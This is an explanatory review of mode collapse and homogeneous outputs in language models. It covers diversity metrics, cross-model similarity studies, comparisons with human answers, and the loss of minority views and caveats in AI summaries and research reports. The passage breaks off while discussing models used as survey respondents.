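# Mode collapse and generic phrasing in language models, and how to keep distinctive content

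## What mode collapse is and how it is measured

Mode collapse occurs when a language model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers even though many would be acceptable. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the request "Tell me a joke about coffee". Five separate requests all produced the same joke, in which the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Longer texts repeat less exactly, but three stories about a bear all opened with an old bear ambling through a forest or the morning mist, and two of them said the bear had walked its path for fifteen years.

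Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every prompt defines a distribution over complete answers, and the user reads one sample from it. The mode is the most probable output, or more loosely any peak of probability. If an answer has fifty tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, the model would return that exact answer to the same prompt about 60% of the time (0.99 to the fiftieth power). If each token had a probability of 0.5, the model would almost never repeat the answer.

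Developers shape this distribution in stages. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues a prompt the way similar texts usually continue. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. Preference training uses judgments of which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to those judgments and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, while direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly on the compared pairs. Many developers add reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where an automatic test decides whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs correctly. In *Where does output diversity collapse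 in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the openly released Olmo 3 models through these stages and found that the stage at which most variety disappeared varied with the training data.

### From image generators to language models

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a kind of image generator. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. The "modes" are the peaks of the real data, and a collapsed generator reproduces only a few of them. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different random inputs to the same image. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse, such as producing several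 images of the same dog from different angles, is common. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) proves that the generator is pushed toward collapse because, against a fixed discriminator, it does best by turning every input into the one image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real.

Model collapse occurs when developers train new models on the output of older ones and the distortions grow from one generation to the next. Mode collapse is a different process, but it can contribute to model collapse, as *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) shows for a simple image generator.

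The term "mode collapse" reached language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version that followed instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 produced nearly the same answer on every try, that there is no one answer, and many single tokens had a probability above 99%. For a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42, whereas text-davinci-002 had a pronounced peak at 97. Editing the middle of an answer often left its ending almost unchanged. Janus first attributed these patterns to RLHF, including in the post's original title, but then learned that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. The corrected post keeps the observations but does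 not settle their cause. The term is therefore safer to use for a pattern in outputs, whatever training produced it.

### Four effects under one name

Later writers broadened the term further. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) applied it to authorship. In its study of 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, successive versions became less able to take on different authors' perspectives. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* also applies the term to the recognisable style that readers call "ChatGPTese" or "AI slop". The term now covers at least four effects, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

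*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intra-model repetition, in which one model gives similar responses when it receives the same prompt many times, from inter-model homogeneity, in which different models give similar responses. In one of the paper's examples, two of Alibaba's Qwen models returned the same nine-word motto, beginning "Empower Your Journey", for a social media page about success and wealth. One effect can occur without the other. If one model always compared time to a river and another always compared it to a thief, each would repeat itself, but the two would still differ. A user can avoid intra-model repetition by consulting several models, but this doesn't avoid inter-model homogeneity.

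Content may also drift toward a common view. For instance, a summary of fifty public comments might leave out the three that object. A reader can detect this loss in a single output if they can compare it with the source or with the range of opinion it should represent. The spread among repeated outputs is a poor measure of this loss. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model's outputs could remain statistically far apart even if it had lost whole viewpoints.

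A stock phrase is a word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model uses far more often than human writers do. A text full of stock phrases may still contain an unusual argument.

### When narrowing is wanted

Training is meant to narrow a model's outputs to some extent. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types and describes what a user would consider a real difference between two answers for each type.

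| Type of request | Example | What may usefully vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | A throw of an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method, with the answer fixed |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The strategy |
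| Encyclopedic question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, genre, setting, tone |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The view taken |

Encouraging variety on every task would be harmful in the first row. Jain and colleagues warn that on encyclopedic questions it could lead a model to misrepresent history. In the last two rows, uniform answers deprive users of the ideas or views they asked for.

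Narrowing can be a drawback even when only one answer is right, because a common way to improve accuracy is to sample many solutions and take the majority answer. In tests by Karouzos and colleagues on school mathematics problems, voting over 16 samples raised accuracy by 24 percentage points for the Olmo 3 base model and 0.4 for its reasoning version. Most of that difference arises because the base model started at 56% correct and the reasoning version at 93%. But 16 near-copies of a solution also provide little independent evidence, and on questions built around popular misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for every model.

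### The measures

Researchers usually measure mode collapse by taking several outputs for each prompt, computing a single number from them, and averaging that number over prompts. Four such measures are common, and Karouzos and colleagues give formulas for all of them.

Lexical diversity, or variety in the words used, is the easiest to count. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the simplest score divides the number of distinct n-grams by the total number. Longer texts reuse more of their n-grams, so this ratio penalises length. The adjusted version divides instead by the number of distinct items that chance would produce. With U distinct n-grams among T in total, and a vocabulary of V items, the score is

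U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T)).

The denominator is the expected number of different items in T random draws from V. Six throws of a die, for example, show about four different faces on average. The final score is the average of the scores for n from 1 to 5.

Semantic diversity is variety in what the outputs mean. To measure it, researchers use an encoder, a network that turns each output into a list of numbers (its embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of outputs.

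The contradiction score uses a classifier that estimates the probability that one sentence entails another and the probability that it contradicts it. The similarity of a pair is the entailment probability minus the contradiction probability, averaged over both orders. The score is again 1 minus the average similarity across pairs. It is near 0 when outputs entail each other, near 1 when they are logically unconnected, and above 1 when contradiction outweighs entailment on average. A high score can mean either that the model represents several positions or that it is merely inconsistent.

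Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted their measure from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of species shares gives an "effective number" of species. For n outputs, one writes all the pairwise similarities into an n-by-n matrix, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides the matrix by n. Its eigenvalues λ, which describe how much of the sample lies along each independent direction, are then non-negative and sum to one, like shares of a population. The Vendi score is

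exp(−Σ λ log λ).

It equals 1 when all outputs are identical and n when all are completely dissimilar.

In a sample of four outputs where three are identical and the fourth is unrelated, the three pairs of identical outputs have distance 0 and the three pairs that include the fourth have distance 1, so the mean distance is 3/6 = 0.5. The similarity matrix has a three-by-three block of 1s for the identical outputs and a single 1 on the diagonal for the fourth. Dividing the matrix by four gives eigenvalues of 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0. The entropy is −(0.75 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.25) ≈ 0.562, and its exponential is about 1.75, so the sample effectively contains about 1.75 different answers, compared with two for an even split. If the fourth output contradicted the other three instead of being unrelated to them, the contradiction score could rise from about 0.5 to about 1.

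As the number of distinct answers grows, mean distance levels off while the Vendi score keeps rising. In a large sample split evenly into unrelated groups of identical outputs, two, four and eight groups give mean distances of about 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, but Vendi scores of 2, 4 and 8. Mean distance is therefore least sensitive when variety is greatest, which is one of Friedman and Dieng's objections to it.

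Lexical and semantic measures can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, the Olmo 3 reasoning model used more varied wording than the base model (its adjusted n-gram score was 0.80, up from 0.23), but its stories were more alike (mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

### Baselines and validity

A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues found that one model's answers to the same prompt usually had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random across prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a rough length and a register, even when their ideas differ. They measured pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor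 for time. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

The shared prompt therefore explains much of the apparent convergence, but not all of it, since Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. Their revised text describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale. The most informative baseline, a matched set of human answers, is still missing. Ideas can also be labelled directly, without using embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each of 750 metaphors from 15 models compared time to, and 80.5% compared it to a river.

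These measures have had little testing. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 of them on collections of 10,000 items that differed only in the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did so badly on real sentences that they advise against it. The Vendi score's average rank correlation with the true order was 0.77, and the best measure, which builds a graph over the embeddings, reached 0.88. But results for individual measures varied with the encoder, and findings from 10,000 Wikipedia sentences may not carry over to 16 answers to one prompt.

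Human judgment is a more direct test. Jain and colleagues asked people whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs differed in a way that would matter to a user. Embedding distance correlated with the majority verdict at 0.78, and vocabulary measures at 0.63. Language models given the definition of a real difference for each type of request reached 0.90 to 0.94. The language models' result is promising but rests on only 15 pairs per type, and Schaeffer and colleagues note a circularity in using language models as judges, since they tend to favour text that resembles their own.

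### Diversity beside quality

Nonsense can score well on measures of diversity. Janus raised the temperature to 1.9, which flattens the token probabilities before each draw, and got incoherent text that would score very well on a count of distinct n-grams. For this reason, Friedman and Dieng recommend using their diversity score only alongside a measure of quality.

Ordinary mistakes inflate diversity too, and are harder to notice. A model that gets half its sums wrong will produce varied answers, and training that removes the errors will lower its diversity score. Karouzos and colleagues isolated this effect by computing embedding distance once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones. On a test of instructions with checkable format rules, 83% of the fall in diversity persisted among correct outputs. On a programming test, less than 10% did, so the fall there came mostly from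 the removal of errors.

Creative work has no answer key, so researchers use human or model judges. A model judge preferred the stories of the final Olmo 3 assistants to those of the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, although mean distance had dropped by more than half. Jain and colleagues doubt that such results show a general trade-off between diversity and quality. They think the apparent trade-off may be partly due to scoring both without regard to the task, for instance by rewarding new vocabulary in a story whose plot has not changed.

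## How similar the answers of today's models are

### Open questions from real users

Early tests of mode collapse mostly used artificial tasks, such as producing random numbers or names. To get questions that people actually ask, Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4o pick out those with more than one good answer. The resulting 26,070 queries form the Infinity-Chat dataset. About 58% ask for creative content and 15% for ideas, and a query can belong to several categories.

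The similarity measurements use only 100 of these queries. More than 70 models answered each query 50 times, and the October 2026 revision of the paper gives detailed results for 25 of the models. The sampling settings excluded only the least likely tokens, which left plenty of room for random variation. Even so, a model's 50 answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

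The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from competing companies, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Scores near 0.71 are weak evidence of shared ideas, since different ideas typically score at least as high.

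Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each query, took the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model kept to its own distinct answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. An average of about eight therefore indicates that the models overlap considerably but remain distinguishable.

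The best-known example in the paper is the request for a metaphor about time. The original version described the answers as two clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver, while the revision describes only two prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original study's answers, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving, so the pattern is one dominant image with many rare alternatives. Of the twelve topics they tested, including love, food and the Internet, time produced the least variety within each model.

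The Infinity-Chat study also tests how well automatic scores match human ratings. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, 25 for each of 750 single answers and 500 pairs of answers. They compared these judgments with scores from reward models, scores from language models acting as judges, and the probabilities that language models assigned to the texts. All three tracked the average human rating less well when the answers were close in quality or when the raters disagreed with one another.

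Part of this drop occurs because correlations usually shrink when the items cover a narrower range. Automatic scores are still a poor guide to choosing among good answers, but the result does not show that the scorers favour the most common answer.

### One-word answers from 105 models

One-word answers are easier to compare because they either match or do not. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models the same 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. The October 2026 version covers models from more than twenty developers and five years of releases.

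Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer accounted for 58%. When models were asked simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The one-word limit does not cause this pattern, since oak still came first in 95% of replies without it. The most common painter did change, from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh.

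Word frequency alone does not explain the models' answers. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but of 828 vegetables the models named, 92% were carrot and only 4 were potato. Models that did not give the top answer usually gave the same second choice. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

Parikh scored each model by surprisal, a measure of how unexpected its answers are given everyone else's. The score of a single answer, in bits, is

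−log₂ [(n + 1) / (N + V)].

N is the number of answers that all the other models gave in the category, and n is how many of those match the answer being scored. V is the number of different answers in the category, including the scored model's own. Adding 1 to n keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers of 20 kinds. An answer that occurred 790 times would score about 0.1 bits, one that occurred 52 times about 4, and one that never occurred about 9.7. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. Each additional bit means its answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models.

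| Model | Surprisal (bits) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (small open model) | 5.30 | 4.90–5.69 |
| Hermes 4 70B (community-tuned) | 3.68 | 3.09–4.39 |
| WizardLM-2 (community-tuned) | 3.04 | 2.72–3.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 1.69–2.29 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 | 1.50–2.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.67 | 1.45–1.91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.60 | 1.39–1.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 1.24–1.60 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.37 | 1.18–1.56 |
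| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.35 | 1.15–1.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.30 | 1.13–1.49 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 | 1.09–1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.19 | 1.03–1.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (lowest of all 105) | 1.00 | 0.86–1.15 |

The 53 models from the leading US laboratories averaged 1.54 bits, and the 27 from Chinese laboratories averaged 1.59. Small open models averaged 2.33. The average was 2.50 for persona- and community-tuned models, which outside developers adapt for purposes such as role-play. Many of the intervals overlap, so small differences in rank mean little.

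A model can score high by giving the same unusual answers every time, as Claude Fable 5 did when it named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs. It can also score high by varying its answers, as WizardLM-2 did. When Parikh set the temperature to 0, which makes a model return its most probable tokens, WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest in that test. Its most probable answers were therefore highly conventional. This check works only for some models, because 47 of the 105 services ignored the temperature setting, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5.

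Errors also raise the score. Of 22 Phi-4 answers that no other model gave, 15 were valid, and most of the other 7 were off topic, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Reasoning before the answer lowered the score. Among 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, the average score was 2.10 bits without reasoning and 1.54 bits with the default settings.

### Comparison with people

People also repeat one another. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river is among the oldest human images of time, so a model that relies on it may be reproducing a human habit. They tried to collect human answers for comparison but discarded the responses because they suspected language models had written most of them.

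Parikh avoided this problem by using surveys from around 2004 in which US undergraduates listed members of a category. Counting only the first item on each list, the most common answer made up an average of 36% of human responses across 20 categories, compared with 69% of model responses. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named their own. Oak was the first tree listed by 31% of the students. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of them, but it accounted for only 3 of 828 model answers.

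The tasks differed because the students wrote lists and the models gave single words. The shared categories also tend to have an obvious favourite answer. The gap remained when each model got one vote, as each person did. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of different answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

For *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave the same three creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different developers. One, the Alternate Uses Task, asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a fork. The models' answers were individually about as original as the human ones, but they were more like one another. The average embedding distance between two models' lists was 0.459, compared with 0.738 between two people's. Longer or more uniform phrasing could not explain the whole difference, because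 a gap remained when Wenger and Kenett compared only the one-word uses (0.708 against 0.850).

Wenger and Kenett also compared five models from Meta's Llama family with one another. The average distance between the models' answers on the Alternate Uses Task was 0.441, almost the same as the 0.445 for models from unrelated developers. Choosing a model from another company therefore added very little variety.

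Both comparisons found much less variety among models than among people, but Wenger and Kenett tested models from 2024, and Parikh compared single-word answers. The size of the gap is unknown for longer answers from current models. Jiang and colleagues collected human ratings of model answers, but no answers written by people.

### Similar meaning, different wording

Two long answers can make the same points in different words, or share a topic while making different points. To separate these possibilities, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, applied 25 measures to answers from 18 models. Each model answered 279 Infinity-Chat queries 30 times. For every measure they computed the average distance between two answers to the same prompt from one model (D_same) and from two different models (D_diff). They also computed the distance between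 answers drawn at random from all prompts and models (D_random). They combined these as

N = (D_random − D_diff) / (D_random − D_same).

N is 1 when answers from different models are as close as repeated answers from one model, and 0 when they are as far apart as random answers.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
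| Content matched sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Richness of vocabulary | 21.57 | 38.18 | 46.46 | 0.332 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Type of closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words, each with its own vocabulary and its own ways of beginning and ending an answer. But N exaggerates this contrast between meaning and wording. Random pairs usually answer different questions, so any two answers to the same question look close in meaning by comparison. Openings depend much less on the question, and most random pairs come from two different models, so N for openings would be low in any case. Qiu and colleagues therefore treat N only as a ranking.

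The embedding distance between answers from different models was 1.7 times the distance between repeated answers from the same model. The sentence-level distance was 1.2 times as large, and the distance between openings was almost five times as large. Much of the difference between models is therefore in presentation, although some of the content differs too.

Human judgments support measuring meaning and form separately. Eight raters compared 90 pairs of model answers, first for overall similarity and then for similarity in meaning and form. Similarity scores from whole-answer embeddings correlated with the meaning ratings at 0.417, compared with 0.606 for sentence-by-sentence matching. The embedding scores correlated only weakly with the form ratings (0.140, not statistically significant). One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.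 The raters wrote no answers of their own, so the study has no human baseline for variety.

### Whether models are converging

The claim that models are growing more alike rests mainly on comparisons of embeddings. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models by release date and compared those from different providers within each group. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average embedding distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On 100 Infinity-Chat queries, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The downward trend appeared in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, each using a different random choice of models to represent the providers. However, each model answered each prompt only once, and the study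 has no human baseline.

Qiu and colleagues found the same decline in embedding distance, but many of their other measures moved the opposite way. They followed five families of open-weight models, with one release per family each year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between repeated answers from one model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them. The distance between answers from different models changed significantly on 21 and rose on 14.

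Each model became more consistent in how common its words are, while the differences between models grew. The distance within a model fell from 0.097 to 0.080, and the distance between models rose from 0.138 to 0.183. The density of function words, such as "the" and "of", followed the same pattern.

Two measures of how close models' answers are in meaning moved in opposite directions between 2024 and 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, but the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%. Since sentence-level matching agreed better with the human raters, models may be converging on the broad subject of an answer while diverging on its specific points. In formatting, models became more alike in whether they use lists, but the distance between their closings rose by 169%.

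This evidence comes from only 15 open-weight models, mostly small ones, and their sizes varied between years. The 25 measures also overlap, so the 14 increases are not 14 independent findings. The evidence is still enough to show that embedding distance can fall without convergence in every respect.

The one-word answers show no uniform trend either. In Parikh's data, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several Claude 5 models moved away from the common answers. Across six major developers, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27. When Parikh separated small models from flagship models, the correlation weakened to −0.12, indistinguishable from no trend.

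### Asking several models instead of one

A user who wants a range of views might put the same question to several models. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) measured how much variety this adds in psychotherapy, where experts can reasonably interpret the same case in different ways. Sixteen models from ten families each wrote interpretations of 15 fictional cases in Spanish. The researchers kept 7,082 texts after removing defective outputs.

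The average Vendi score for a panel of sixteen models was 1.69, the equivalent of fewer than two completely dissimilar answers. Sixteen texts by a single model about the same case scored 1.43, so using sixteen different models added only 0.26. The true gain may be somewhat larger because the instructions listed ten schools of therapy in an order that varied between runs. All the models in a panel saw the same order, while the single model's texts came from several different orders, which probably made them more varied.

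The score of 1.69 is low partly because the texts discuss the same case in similar vocabulary and the instructions fixed their structure and length, so it does not mean that the panel held fewer than two opinions. If every pair in a set of sixteen had a similarity of 0.7, roughly the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, the Vendi score would be about 3.9. That level is only a rough guide because it came from other prompts and another encoder, but it puts the realistic maximum far below sixteen.

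The score may also not capture differences of interpretation. Cases written to allow several readings averaged 1.675, slightly less than the 1.695 for cases where a common approach works poorly. Either the score missed the extra readings, or the cases did not produce them. Four therapists checked the cases for plausibility, but none wrote interpretations for comparison, so there is no human baseline.

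These results mean that a second model usually adds something that a second run of the first would not, but several models together add less variety than their number suggests. Picking a known outlier is unreliable, because which model is the outlier depends on the rest of the panel. GPT-4o gave the most divergent interpretation in 67% of runs in an earlier panel of three models, but in 20% of runs in the panel of sixteen.

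Agreement between models also deserves less weight than agreement between independent people. If three assistants all suggest the same gift or the same reading of a case, they may share a default answer, as nearly all the models Parikh tested did when asked to name a tree.

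## What happens to minority and unusual views in summaries, simulated opinions and advice

Minority views can disappear when models summarize responses to public consultations, answer surveys in place of real people, or advise on problems that human communities have long discussed. The loss is easier to study in these uses than in jokes or metaphors, because human answers usually exist for comparison. But people who answer a consultation rarely get to restore what a summary lost, as a writer can after a model revises an essay, because officials may read only the summary and cannot tell what it leaves out.

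### How a summary loses disagreement

Opinion smoothing occurs when a summary merges distinct positions into a single sentiment. Suppose 55 of 100 critics admire the acting in a film and 45 find it wooden. "The acting was fairly well received" may be a fair average, but hardly any of the critics said it. Such disagreement is common. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026), a language model classified critics' reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. About 40% of the films received directly opposed judgments on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing.

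Rare points can vanish completely when a summariser uses frequency as a measure of importance. If a summary includes only the five most common points, a point that 4% of reviewers made will appear in none of the summaries, rather than in 4% of them, however many are generated, as long as five other points are more common. Selecting by frequency can also leave out important points, such as a warning from one reviewer in a hundred that the strobe lighting could trigger seizures.

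Many older summarisers had an explicit rule to favour content that appeared often. Language models have no such rule, but Aghaebe and colleagues argue that, as they write, these models often side with the majority when opinions conflict. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5 and one mid-sized open model handled disagreement reasonably well, but others did much worse. The researchers therefore prefer belief-level aggregation, which sets the balance of opinion before the model writes anything.

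### Minority opinions in public consultations

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures how well summaries represent individual participants. The researchers had 4,500 people in the United States rate summaries of public opinion from the standpoint of their own views. They used these ratings to train a small model that estimates, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a single opinion. They then collected 1,000 new opinions on tariff policy and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and had language models summarise each full set.

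They identified minorities in two ways. They counted participants who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. They also turned the opinions into embeddings and looked for outliers, meaning texts much more isolated than their nearest neighbours. They did this separately for each stance on tariffs and each topic on AI, so that an outlier was an unusual argument for a position rather than just an unpopular position.

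Every model's summaries represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. Outliers scored lower for most models, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002. Gaps of a few hundredths are notable because the best and worst of the 18 models in the main test were only 0.05 to 0.1 apart on representativeness.

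The participants who felt in the minority and those who made rare arguments were mostly different people, with an overlap below 10%. One participant who was unsure what tariffs would do felt in the minority, although many others had written much the same. Another made the very rare argument that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, but did not feel in the minority. An organiser who checks only whether the summary includes people who say they are in the minority would therefore miss most of the unusual reasoning.

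The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. The scoring model's ratings correlated moderately with those of individual people (about 0.48), though the best general-purpose model reached only about 0.20. Self-described minorities often wrote hesitantly, and a hesitant opinion may be hard for any summary to represent. The study also had no human-written summaries for comparison. Some of the gap is appropriate, because a short summary of 1,000 opinions has to give a rare one less space, but the study sets no standard for how much less would be fair.

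### Summaries by people and by models

People who summarise the same article make different choices about what matters. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 100 news articles with eleven human summaries each. They scored every summary by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the human summaries of the same article on a scale of 0 to 100. The best and worst human summaries of an article were about 35 points apart on average. The outputs of automatic systems were less than 20 points apart, and those of four language models from 2024 were much closer.

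The comparison with the four language models is uneven, because eleven summaries will usually cover a wider range than four. But the full set of systems, most of them from 2017 to 2019, outnumbered the human writers and still had a narrower range. A bigger limitation is that ROUGE counts shared words. Two summaries can get the same score while emphasising different facts, so the result shows less variety in wording but only suggests less variety in content.

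Individually, the uniform summaries were at least as good as the human ones. In a separate test on 48 documents, three raters gave Claude 3.5 and the human writers almost the same marks for relevance (4.26 and 4.22 out of 5), and they picked a given Claude summary as the best of the set almost twice as often as a given human one. The uniformity is a loss for readers as a group rather than for any one reader, because people who read different human summaries will between them learn more of what an article contained than people who all read similar ones.

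### Dropped limits on research findings

A qualification in a text is like a minority view in that it is easy to leave out. Phrases such as "in this sample" or "except in older patients" are short, and sentences read more smoothly without them.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific and medical papers from ten models. They looked for three signs that a summary had broadened a paper's conclusion: it turned a claim about some patients into a claim about patients in general, put a past-tense result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The odds that a summary contained such a generalisation were nearly five times as high for models as for experts summarising the same medical articles.

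Asking for accuracy did not help. Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries under a plain prompt and 80 when the prompt asked it to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models' summaries were closest to the originals and did not differ significantly from them. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were true, and their odds ratio counts a change of tense the same as an unsupported medical recommendation, which is a much more serious fault.

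More recent systems that read many sources and write long reports with citations have a related problem. Their conclusions can be more decisive than the cited documents justify, which *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls "smoothing". To measure it, one AI agent searches the cited documents for support for each main conclusion in a report, and another searches them for exceptions and counter-evidence. A judge model then rates the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), where 3 or more means materially too strong.

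By this standard, at least 22% of each of the seven systems' conclusions were too strong on each of four sets of questions. The share was 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. For example, one report stated that a family of image-recognition models needs far fewer parameters and is less prone to overfitting (memorising its training examples). The evidence supported lower training costs in particular comparisons, but showed that these models can overfit more when data are scarce. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's decisions to mark a claim as too strong, so its individual verdicts are uncertain, but the differences between systems are too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

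Part of the cause is that both models relied mainly on search extracts, which seldom include a paper's caveats. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the two models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing the documents or the instruction alone reduced overstatement much less.

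Missing caveats can change a reader's decision. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had a model condense 300 sections of company filings to about 4% of their length. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the originals but 9% in the summaries. Two other models then judged each company's outlook as negative, neutral or positive. Their verdicts on the summary and the full text differed in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7% when they read the full text twice. Restoring the missing context recovered the original verdict in 37% of the changed cases, about twice the rate for restoring an equal number of other facts. The readers in this experiment were models, so the effect on human investors is unknown.

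### Models as survey respondents

Some researchers now use models in place of survey respondents, a practice they call silicon sampling. The prompt describes a person, and the model is asked to answer as that person would. This tests steerability, the ability to express a requested perspective faithfully.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, compared such answers with a large US election survey from 2020. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection.) They defined 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, and asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They read off the probability of each answer instead of sampling repeatedly.

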